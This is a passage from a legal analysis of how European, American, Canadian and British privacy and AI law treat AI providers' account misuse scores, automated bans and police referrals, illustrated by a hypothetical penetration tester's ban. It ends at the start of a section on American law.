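The GDPR allows profiling, but like any use of personal data, it needs one of the legal bases in Article 6. The most likely one here is the provider's legitimate interests. The GDPR's recitals, which explain the law but don't create rules, accept data processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud as a legitimate interest, and they treat network security similarly. The fraud recital easily covers stolen payment cards and fake accounts. It fits requests for malware less well, though preventing cyberattacks would still seem to be a legitimate interest.

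The provider must also show that the scoring is necessary and that Marta's interests do not outweigh its own. Both depend partly on how long it keeps the data. Under Marta's formula, old flags soon add almost nothing to the score, so a provider using it could hardly argue that it needed years of flags for scoring. It would need another reason to keep them, such as recognising banned users who return. Anthropic may keep safety classification scores for up to seven years, which raises the same question of why they are needed for so long.

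Marta can also object to the profiling under Article 21 because of her particular situation. The provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. She has a good argument, since her job makes the score systematically wrong about her, but the provider can reasonably reply that attackers could make the same objection. At most, she will probably get an employee to review her case.

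A label such as "suspected cybercrime" may also fall under Article 10, which allows companies to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control, or where EU or national law permits it with safeguards. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU held that information about a prosecution counts as offence data even if the accused turns out to be innocent. That case did not concern a company's private suspicions, and national rules on those vary.

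Dutch law, for example, lets a company process offence data to protect itself against crimes that people have committed, or are likely to commit, against the company or its staff. This suits a bank whose customer uses a stolen card better than it suits an AI provider, because if Marta had attacked a website, the victim would have been the website's owner. A provider can reduce this problem by recording the incident only as a breach of its usage policy, which need not be a crime. But that may not be enough if the record still makes clear that the provider is accusing her of hacking.

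### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The main judgment on it is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. Under that judgment, Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way.

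A lender refused OQ, whom the judgment identifies only by initials, a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also maintained that its customers, rather than SCHUFA itself, made the lending decisions.

The CJEU disagreed. It held that calculating the score was itself a decision when the bank drew strongly on it, because an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly. SCHUFA could have said that it had made no decision, and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

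Marta's provider both calculates the score and acts on it, so her case involves a decision even without the SCHUFA ruling. The ruling matters more when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. Microsoft, for instance, gives its Azure customers a report that ranks potentially abusive users. If a customer's software automatically banned everyone above a certain score, Microsoft's scoring might legally count as the decision, and the companies would have to work out which of them was responsible for it. If administrators used the report only to choose whose activity to read, and then decided for themselves what to do, the argument that the scoring was the decision would be much weaker.

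The same reasoning casts doubt on human review that never changes the outcome. When misuse is so rare that most flagged accounts are innocent, competent reviewers should clear most of them. If reviewers uphold 95% of the flags, the most likely explanation is that they barely examined the accounts.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this kind of review in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the drivers learned of the closures from a notice that they had broken their contracts, and they lost considerable income. Uber argued that people had been involved in the decisions, but the court found that their reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection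 rights* (2023).

*Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) describes the court's ruling as largely a victory for the drivers. The court treated several processes as automated decisions, including the calculation of "fraud probability scores". The ruling is probably the closest European precedent for an AI provider's account score, since both kinds of score use past behaviour to estimate how likely a user is to abuse the service. The court ruled eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, which made its view easier to defend.

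In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). An employee who has only Marta's score and a "confirm" button would not meet that standard. Reading the prompts would show a reviewer that she was testing a client's chatbot.

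### How serious the effect must be

A Belgian case against Meta provides the best comparison between acting on content and acting on an account. A court in Ghent considered Meta's removal of individual posts and its use of a shadow ban, which makes a user's posts harder to find without telling the user. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the court found the shadow ban significant enough for Article 22, but not the removals. It also found that Meta had failed to tell the user about the automated decision, its logic or its expected consequences.

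By that reasoning, the first block on Marta's account falls outside Article 22, even if it irritates her. The stricter filters are harder to judge. They resemble the removal of a post if they block one answer a month, but they look more like a shadow ban if they block most of her security work and the provider hides the reason. OpenAI came close to a shadow ban when it rerouted some Codex users to an older model without notifying them.

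A ban is the strongest candidate for an automated decision that significantly affects a user, and a fine against Uber supports that view. On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud, for example because a driver seemed to take detours to inflate fares. The French regulator, the CNIL, worked on the case with the Dutch authority. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the decisions involved no human and significantly affected drivers because they could not earn while their accounts were blocked.

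Uber rejects much of this. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company told Reuters its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. The regulator still treated the temporary suspensions as significant. If the courts agree, an AI provider can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by keeping its own suspensions short. But Uber has appealed, as the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms, and the courts may disagree with the regulator. By May 2026, companies had overturned or were still challenging close to 40% of the total value of announced GDPR fines.

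Marta's case is also weaker than a driver's, because Uber was the drivers' source of income, whereas she can open an account with another AI company the same afternoon. But she may have built her working methods around one coding agent and may lose years of stored conversations. Courts have also applied Article 22 to decisions that don't end anyone's livelihood. In August 2026, according to PPC Land, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company for running automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. A ban that interrupts paid work would probably be significant, but a court could easily decide the opposite about someone who used the chatbot for recipes.

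The same ban may therefore be lawful for one user and unlawful for another, and the provider often won't know which kind of user it is banning. A cautious provider would treat every ban of an established personal account as significant. It could still let software close accounts that a script has just opened.

### Can the provider use an exception?

If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception in Article 22(2) applies. The CJEU calls Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so the provider must respect Marta's right even if she doesn't claim it. This matters because Dutch survey research found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

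One exception covers decisions that are necessary for a contract with the user. The provider could argue that it can't run a safe service for millions of people if an employee has to approve every ban. That argument is persuasive for mass-produced fake accounts, which are too numerous for staff to review, but less so for Marta, a paying customer with a history. The software could have suspended her coding agent at once and left the decision on a permanent ban to an employee.

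Another exception applies when EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the user. Under Recital 71, such a law may authorise automated decisions for purposes that include monitoring fraud and tax evasion and ensuring "the security and reliability of a service". The last purpose sounds like misuse monitoring, but the provider would still have to find a law that authorises its decisions. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act is a poor candidate because it probably doesn't cover private chats and requires an individual assessment anyway.

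The CJEU also expects an authorising law to require sound statistics and measures to reduce errors and discrimination. Many account scores might not meet these requirements, because they can count one harmless project several times and reproduce their classifiers' bias against some languages.

The remaining exception is explicit consent. A clause deep in the terms of service is unlikely to qualify. Users can also withdraw consent, and the people a provider most wants to monitor presumably would.

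When a decision draws on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, the provider needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, even if one of the ordinary exceptions applies. Chats contain a great deal of such data. A score for cyber misuse can mostly avoid it, but a note that a user has talked about suicide is almost certainly health data. Automatically closing an account because of such a note would be much harder to justify than using it to make ChatGPT answer more gently, which may not have a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply.

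### What Marta can ask for

Where a provider relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) gives the user the right to obtain human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. Marta would point to the client's instructions for the chatbot test. The provider would not satisfy the rule by rejecting her appeal automatically or by giving it to an employee who lacked the power to reopen the account.

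She could also ask why the provider banned her. The leading case, again about credit, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU states that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in terms an ordinary reader can follow. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, which most people couldn't understand.

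The judgment suggests that a company might do this by explaining how different data would have changed the result. The provider could tell Marta that the jailbreak prompts on day 14 counted more heavily than her other flags, and that without them she would have kept her account. Under the formula, her score on day 16 would have been about 5 without that flag, which is enough for stricter filters but well short of a ban. She would then know which prompts to explain. An attacker who received the same message would learn that jailbreak attempts count heavily, which is fairly obvious, but would not learn either threshold or the rate at which flags fade.

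If an explanation would reveal details that a provider regards as trade secrets, the provider can't simply refuse to give it. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), it must disclose the details to a court or a data protection authority, which decides what the person may see. Similarly, an independent reviewer could check a ban without telling the user how the detector works. A provider that wants to keep its detection methods from attackers has a stronger argument for secrecy than a company protecting its business, but it still has to make that argument to the court or authority.

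Marta can get her data without showing that Article 22 applies. Under Article 15, people can ask any company for the personal data it holds about them, and a score attached to a named account is personal data. The clearest precedent concerns Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student. After X, formerly Twitter, quietly restricted his account, he represented himself in a GDPR case before the Amsterdam district court, which issued an order in his favour on July 4, 2024 (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024).

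The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that X had to explain the factors behind the automated restriction. It also had to give Mekić insight into his "reputation scores", the labels on his account, and a system called Guano that records the measures X takes against each user. X would owe €4,000 for every day of delay after the first month. An AI company's flags, risk ratings and restriction history are very similar to this data.

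X appealed and lost. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that Mekić had by then received only about 10% of his data, and that X had cited possible company secrets. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (2026), Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, answered questions from the Dutch parliament about the appeal ruling. She concluded that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances, but regarded the ruling as an application of existing law to particular facts. Another court could therefore still accept a well-supported refusal.

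One such reason might be that disclosure would help people evade moderation. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion for the appeal, Irion, Leerssen and Metikos thought that risk was limited in Mekić's case. It may be greater for an AI provider, which can't take back an answer the way X can take down a post. A court could let Marta see her past scores and labels but not the details of any detector still in use.

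### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

Mekić won a second case a day later, under the Digital Services Act. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, writes that X broke Article 17 by hiding his account from search suggestions without a proper explanation, and Article 12 by failing to provide a suitable point of contact. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believed this was the first case in which a court awarded a user damages under the Act.

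Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. When a hosting service restricts someone for posting illegal content or breaking its terms, it must state the facts and rule it relied on, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. Suspending all or part of the service counts as a restriction. It is unsettled whether a chatbot that saves conversations is a hosting service, since storage is only part of what it does. If it is, Marta should get such a statement for her ban, and perhaps for the stricter filters as well.

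The duty to hear complaints, in Article 20, is narrower because, like Article 23, it probably covers only public features, such as ChatGPT's shared links. It requires online platforms to offer a free complaints system for at least six months after a decision, and forbids them to settle complaints by software alone. At least under this Act, Marta would probably have a stronger right to complain about a deleted public link than about losing her whole account.

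Users can't easily rely on free speech law instead. In the Meta case, the Ghent court held that the user could not invoke the European right to free expression directly against a private company. According to IRIS Merlin (2025), the right could still influence how the court interpreted Meta's duty to perform its contracts in good faith. Marta could likewise argue that a provider breaks its contract if it takes her subscription fee and bans her without a reason.

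### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Neither its ban on social scoring nor its ban on predicting crime fits Marta's case well, though critics of account scores might cite them.

The AI Act's ban on social scoring covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Marta's provider evaluated her over time and treated her badly as a result. But it used data from its chatbot to restrict her use of the same chatbot, so the contexts are related. The Act's recitals also protect lawful evaluations made for a specific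 purpose.

She would do better to argue that the ban was disproportionate, since she lost her whole account, including harmless uses such as translation, over five flags in 16 days. That might succeed against a provider that permanently banned people for trivial violations, but seems unlikely to if the provider believed, even wrongly, that she was building tools for break-ins.

The legal position would change if the provider sold its scores to landlords or employers. A landlord who rejected an applicant because of her chatbot history would be using data from an unrelated context, which is close to what the AI Act's ban on social scoring is meant to prevent. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the ban even when one organisation produces the score and another uses it. A database of misuse flags shared among AI companies would be less clearly unlawful, because those companies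 offer similar services and face similar misuse.

The other ban covers AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Act is aimed at predictions from characteristics such as nationality, place of residence or debt. OpenAI's assessment of an account's "overall potential for misuse" can sound like a prediction of crime, particularly in cybersecurity, where much misuse is criminal, but Marta's score rests on requests she sent. Her score would come closer to what the Act bans if it rose because she lived in a particular country or had just opened her account.

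The Commission's guidelines also say that the ban does not cover most companies that profile customers to protect their ordinary business, even if they assess the risk of a crime in the process. The ban can apply to a company that acts on behalf of the police or is legally required to assess customers for particular crimes. A provider that scored accounts for its own safety filters would therefore probably fall outside the ban, but it would have to reconsider whether the ban applied if a government later required it to predict which users would commit violence.

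### Proposed changes to Article 22

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new version would replace people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The rewrite was still a proposal when the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026.

The proposal's change to the contract exception matters more than its change in form, because under the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 is already a prohibition with exceptions. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead. Marta would therefore lose her best argument against the exception, which is that an employee could have read her prompts in 15 minutes.

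PPC Land notes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text. That is probably true of the lack of human involvement, but Uber's failure to inform drivers would still have been a violation. Marta could also still demand an explanation and a human review after the ban. For her, the main effect of the reform would be that human review came after the ban instead of before it, so she would be without her account while she waited.

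### Is this the kind of profiling the law disfavours?

The best argument that European law treats account scores as profiling starts from their similarity to practices that European courts and regulators have already condemned. Like Uber's software, the software that banned Marta detected suspicious behaviour, compared it with a threshold and shut her out. Her score also affected work unrelated to the flags, and she could not see the score or correct it before she lost the account. Article 22 exists because people are in a weak position against this kind of judgement, and the provider's good intentions do not make the judgement more accurate.

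However, the GDPR permits profiling in principle. It lists reliability and behaviour among the things companies may evaluate, treats fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, and mentions the security of a service as a purpose that could justify automated decisions. SCHUFA judged OQ partly by how other people with similar characteristics had behaved, whereas Marta's provider used her own requests on its service to decide what that service should do for her. If someone has tried to get malware nine times, the provider has reason to be cautious without relying on stereotypes.

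The second argument is stronger when applied to scoring, and the first when applied to automatic bans. An account score is almost always profiling, but providers can usually justify it if they use recent, relevant data, tell users about the score and let them see their own records. The score becomes legally doubtful when software alone uses it to take away something a person depends on. Under European law, a provider is therefore fairly free to send Marta's account to a reviewer on day 14, but much less free to close it automatically on day 16.

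Because Article 22 applies only to significant effects, a provider can avoid it by imposing many small restrictions instead of one large one. If Marta's stricter filters prolonged themselves for months, no single refusal would be significant, though together the refusals could harm her more than a week's suspension. A court could address this by following the Ghent ruling, since a shadow ban is also made up of many small losses of visibility. It would then consider the restrictions' total effect on Marta.

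## How United States, Canadian and British law treat account scores

An American company can usually score its own users and close their accounts without giving a reason. The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and the constitutional right to due process limits governments, not companies. Providers also write their own terms of service, which usually let them close an account. Congress and the states have mostly regulated particular kinds of decisions, such as loans and hiring, and left the rest to contracts.

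Racial discrimination is an exception. A federal law from 1866 forbids companies from refusing a contract because of someone's race, so a provider could not ban customers for being Black. But a user whose dialect draws extra false flags would have to prove that the provider discriminated on purpose, so the law offers little protection against the unintentional bias that classifiers produce.

### When a score becomes a consumer report

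The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates "consumer reports", which can include information about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics as well as their credit. An account score could fit that description. However, a consumer report has to come from a consumer reporting agency, which is an organisation that regularly gathers or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A provider that calculates a score and keeps it in-house is not acting as a consumer reporting agency, because it does not supply the score to anyone else.

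The Act also excludes information solely about a company's own dealings with a person. If OpenAI told Anthropic that it had banned a customer for requesting malware, that message alone would probably not be a consumer report.

The Act would treat scores differently if several AI companies sent their flags to one organisation, which returned a combined score for each new customer. The score would no longer reflect only one company's own experience, and the organisation would be gathering information for others. Running it as a non-profit cooperative would not avoid the Act. ChexSystems, which collects reports of closed bank accounts, already operates under the Act.

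The companies could still argue that access to a chatbot is not one of the purposes the Act covers. Those purposes include credit, insurance, employment and a company's legitimate need for information about a transaction the consumer started. Opening a paid account fits that last purpose fairly well. The argument for coverage is weaker if a penetration tester buys access for a business, because the Act mainly protects people acting as consumers.

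If the Act did apply and Anthropic turned away a security teacher because of OpenAI's flags, Anthropic would have to tell the teacher that it had relied on a report, and name the database. The teacher would have the right to see and dispute the file, and the database would generally have 30 days to investigate and to delete anything it couldn't verify. American law gives the teacher no such way to correct a mistake by OpenAI alone.

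### California and Colorado

California's detailed rules on automated decisions probably don't cover a chatbot ban. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies that already use the technology for "significant decisions" have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the requirements for that use. A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or health care. A ride-hailing company whose software dismisses a driver in Los Angeles makes such a decision. An AI provider that bans a freelance programmer probably does not, even if the programmer can't work well without the account, because the provider was selling the programmer a tool, not offering a job.

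Where the rules do apply, a company must tell people about the technology beforehand, explain on request how it reached a decision, and usually let people opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. Its explanations can omit details that would weaken its ability to detect security incidents or resist fraud. An AI provider would probably rely on that exception to keep its thresholds secret if California extended the rules to account bans.

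California's general privacy law is more useful to a banned user. It lets residents ask larger companies for the personal information the companies hold about them, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this includes inferences a company has drawn about someone. A user in San Francisco could therefore ask whether a provider had labelled the account "higher risk". The provider could withhold its formula as a trade secret, but under the attorney general's opinion it would have little basis for withholding the label just because it had produced it.

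Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, then delayed its start to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws concern decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, so neither is likely to help someone who loses a chatbot account.

### Rite Aid's list of suspects

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act without a specific rule on scoring because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In December 2023, the FTC applied this test to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Mayer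 Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes that the FTC also accused the company of violating a 2010 order on data security.

Rite Aid used the system in hundreds of stores from at least October 2012 to July 2020, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. The company kept a watchlist of people it believed had committed or attempted crimes in its stores. Progressive Grocer reports that the list contained tens of thousands of images, many of them low-quality and taken from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When someone appeared to match an image on the list, the software alerted employees.

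The system produced thousands of false matches. Some linked customers to people whom Rite Aid had listed for incidents thousands of miles away, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. Employees who acted on false alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave, called the police or accused them in front of their families. The FTC said the false matches affected people of colour more often, according to Retail Dive, and many involved women, according to Law360's *FTC Places 5-Year Ban On Rite Aid Using AI Facial Recognition Software* (2023). Rite Aid also used the system disproportionately in neighbourhoods where white residents were not the largest group, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, so residents there were more exposed to its errors.

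In much of its complaint, the FTC said Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy regularly or track how often its matches were wrong. Rite Aid eventually told employees to report each "bad match", but did not make sure they did.

Under its settlement with the FTC, Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the company must also set up a monitoring programme if it wants to use such systems for certain purposes later. The order required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid uses another biometric security system, it must tell people when it adds them to a watchlist or acts against them because of a match, and it must answer their complaints in writing.

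### How far the Rite Aid order fits an account flag

The closest parallel to a shop's face recognition system is an AI provider's check for banned users who return under a new name. Both systems compare each newcomer with a list of people the company wants to keep out, and a longer list produces more false matches. If a shop's list contains 20,000 faces and the software wrongly matches an innocent visitor with any given face once in a million comparisons, about 2% of innocent visitors will trigger an alert. AI providers have much longer lists. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and if a check against all of them made one false match per billion comparisons, it would still mistake about 1.1% of new customers for banned ones.

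Rite Aid's software often identified the wrong person, whereas a provider whose account score flags a penetration tester usually has the right account but misunderstands the work. Waiting for an extra check on a chatbot's answer is also less harmful than being searched by an employee in front of your children, and a court might not consider the delay a substantial injury. A ban that cuts off someone's work or destroys years of conversations would be a stronger case for substantial injury.

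Users can't easily avoid a wrongful ban if the provider never tells them which requests caused the flags. But the provider could point to large benefits, since a system that stops even a few serious cyberattacks may justify many brief delays. The FTC would probably have its best case against a provider that automatically banned people, never measured its false positives and ignored appeals, because such a provider would have little evidence that the benefits outweighed the harm.

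The order has limited value as precedent because Rite Aid settled. No court ruled on the FTC's claims, and the order binds only that company. Individuals can't sue under Section 5, so a banned user would have to either persuade the FTC to take up the problem or find a claim under state law.

### What Canada's regulators found

On May 6, 2026, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published joint findings on how OpenAI had collected and used personal information to develop and deploy GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the early models behind ChatGPT. They concluded that OpenAI had gathered too much personal information from the internet and had not obtained valid consent, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). None of the findings concerns account scores or bans.

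The commissioners reached different conclusions about whether OpenAI had fixed the problems. The *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, lists the federal complaint as conditionally resolved because of the company's new safeguards and commitments. British Columbia and Alberta considered theirs unresolved, since their laws require consent that OpenAI can't obtain for data it has scraped. Quebec's commissioner considered some issues conditionally resolved, but not consent. OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings.

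A banned user could still benefit from the commissioners' finding that ChatGPT's data export tool did not always include all the personal information OpenAI held about a user, and that the exported files were hard to understand. Users could request more, but the option was not easy to find. Canada's federal privacy law gives people a general right to see and correct their personal data, which would probably include a score attached to a named account. OpenAI promised to make its exports clearer within six months, a period that ended in November 2026, and to explain how users can challenge incomplete or wrong data.

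The commissioners found that OpenAI violated privacy law in the way it trained its models, but they did not rule on whether it should have reported the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. According to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026), the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said the shooting raised "a separate issue", namely when organisations should have to disclose risks to the authorities, and that Parliament might take it up. Global News had earlier quoted him as saying that Canada could protect people from imminent harm while respecting their privacy, with "appropriate thresholds".

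### Quebec and the new Canadian bills

Quebec already has a rule that suits automated bans. Since September 2023, a company that makes a decision about someone solely by automated means has had to tell them so by the time it announces the decision. If the person asks, the company must explain the reasons and main factors. It must also let them present their side to an employee who can review the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Quebec rule doesn't require the decision to have a significant effect, so a user could invoke it even after losing an account used only for recipes.

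Quebec also requires companies to tell people about technology that can profile them and explain how to activate it. Read literally, this rule would let an attacker leave account scoring switched off. A regulator would probably look for a narrower reading, but the law is aimed largely at commercial tracking and can be awkward to apply to misuse monitoring.

Bill C-36, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would give all Canadians a right to have automated predictions, recommendations and decisions explained. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, companies would have to give an explanation on request if these could have a legal or similarly significant effect. The user could also write to an employee with the power to review the decision. Another law firm, Blakes, notes that the bill covers technology that assists human judgement as well as technology that replaces it. A provider therefore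 couldn't refuse to explain a ban just because an employee had approved it.

Canada's Bill C-36 would let companies use personal information without consent when necessary for network security or the safety of a product, which covers much of misuse monitoring. But this exception would not apply if the purpose was to influence a person's behaviour. A provider that used flags to decide whom to warn might therefore not qualify, because a warning is meant to change what the user does next. Parliament could easily remove the doubt by exempting safety warnings. Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) showed the bill at second reading in July, with no debate yet.

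The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff if the user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to commit suicide or self-harm. This is an event-level duty because it depends on what the user has just said. The bill's chapter on chatbots would not require companies to score accounts or report users to the police, but it would require them to disclose any criteria they use for contacting the police and how often they do so. According to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, a new commission could issue guidance on when to report users to the police.

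Bill C-34 would do less for someone a provider had wrongly restricted. Companies would have to provide a contact person for concerns about the safety measures the bill requires, so a novelist could complain if a chatbot kept mistaking a murder scene for a real threat. But the contact person would only have to receive the complaint and direct the novelist to help, not overturn any decision. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told a parliamentary committee on December 1, 2026 that the bill left 50 key decisions to the cabinet and the new commission. The committee was still holding hearings, so the duties could change (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*).

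### Britain after the 2025 Act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, companies have needed only an ordinary legal basis and safeguards to let software alone make most significant decisions about people. They no longer have to qualify for one of the old article's exceptions. The European Commission has proposed a similar reform for the EU.

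A company must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Software could therefore close an account days before an employee reviews the case. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. As in the EU, a token review would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

The old restrictions still largely apply when a decision relies on sensitive data, such as a note that a user has talked about suicide. A provider has much more freedom to automate decisions based on requests for malware.

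The Act also created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including the prevention of crime. A company that relies on one of these doesn't have to weigh its interests against the user's, though its use of the data must still be necessary. This makes it easier to justify scoring accounts for signs of cybercrime. But a company can't rely on a recognised interest for a significant decision that software makes alone. A provider that wants to ban people automatically must use another legal basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, and weigh the harm to innocent users.

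### What a wrongly banned user could demand

Suppose Marta, the freelance programmer whose provider banned her for testing a client's chatbot, had lived outside the EU. No employee reviewed her ban. Her rights would depend heavily on her address:

| Where Marta lives | Reasons for the ban | Review by a person | Her flags and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state with no general privacy law | No general right | No general right | No general right |
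| California | Probably no right | Probably no right | Yes, with exceptions |
| Toronto, under current law | No specific right | No specific right | Yes, with exceptions |
| Toronto, if Bill C-36 passes | Yes, if the effect is significant | Yes, if the effect is significant | Yes, with exceptions |
| Montreal | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| Manchester | Yes, if the effect is significant | Yes, if the effect is significant | Yes, with exceptions |

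Marta would have the simplest claim in Montreal, because she wouldn't have to prove how much the account mattered to her. In Manchester, as in the EU, she would first have to show that the ban affected her significantly. In Toronto, current law would let her ask for her data and use it to argue that the flags were wrong, but the provider would have no specific duty to reconsider an automated ban.

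None of these rights guarantees that Marta gets her account back. An employee could read her prompts, accept that she had permission for the test and still decide that the provider doesn't want customers who attack chatbots. A review helps most when the provider has made a mistake it would want to correct.

American users may also benefit from other countries' rules, because a provider may find it simpler to offer one appeals process worldwide. If the provider promises every user a human review and then lets software reject the appeals, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive, even though no federal law required the provider to make it.

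## Privacy, police referrals and self-censorship

Privacy law may let users see and contest their flags, but only after a provider has collected information about them. Unlike a request score, an account score requires the provider to keep some history, even if only a running total, and to link each new request to the same account. To follow a banned person to a new account, the provider also needs data about devices, payments or identity documents. Automated flags are often wrong, so a provider that wants to ban people fairly needs employees to read some of the conversations.

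A running total reveals little if it leaks, but a hacker, a court or a curious employee could learn far more by getting hold of stored conversations. The link to a real person matters most when the provider calls the police.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI said in April 2026 that it uses classifiers, reasoning models and other automated tools to look for signs of violence or other violations in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then assess each flagged account or conversation in context, including any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case on for closer review. If they find a violation serious enough for a ban, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

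Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria to rate the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, under the more flexible criteria it disclosed after the Tumbler Ridge attack.

A referral can therefore begin with one message and still depend on the account's history. Suppose a tenant types "I'm going to kill my landlord". A reviewer who sees only that line has to guess whether the tenant means it. A reviewer who can also see the previous three weeks of chats can dismiss the flag if they contain only complaints about a burst pipe, or escalate it if they contain questions about when the landlord is home alone. Reading the history protects an innocent tenant from a police visit, but it requires a stranger to read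 three weeks of the tenant's chats.

Reviewers can also be too lenient. Hoodline (2026) describes a lawsuit that alleges that OpenAI deactivated a user's account in August 2025, and that human reviewers then restored it without warning potential targets. According to the complaint, police arrested the user in January 2026 on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to a company post of October 30 covered in Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI didn't break the number down by country, type of threat or outcome, or give a figure for any earlier quarter. In the first half of 2026, it received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments. If the third-quarter pace of referrals is typical, OpenAI volunteers information about 14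 times as often as governments make emergency requests for it.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as evidence. One concerns a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. If so, the omission is serious, because ChatGPT's replies might show whether he was writing a story or planning an attack.

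Two cases can't show how often the other referrals were justified. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

### What American law permits

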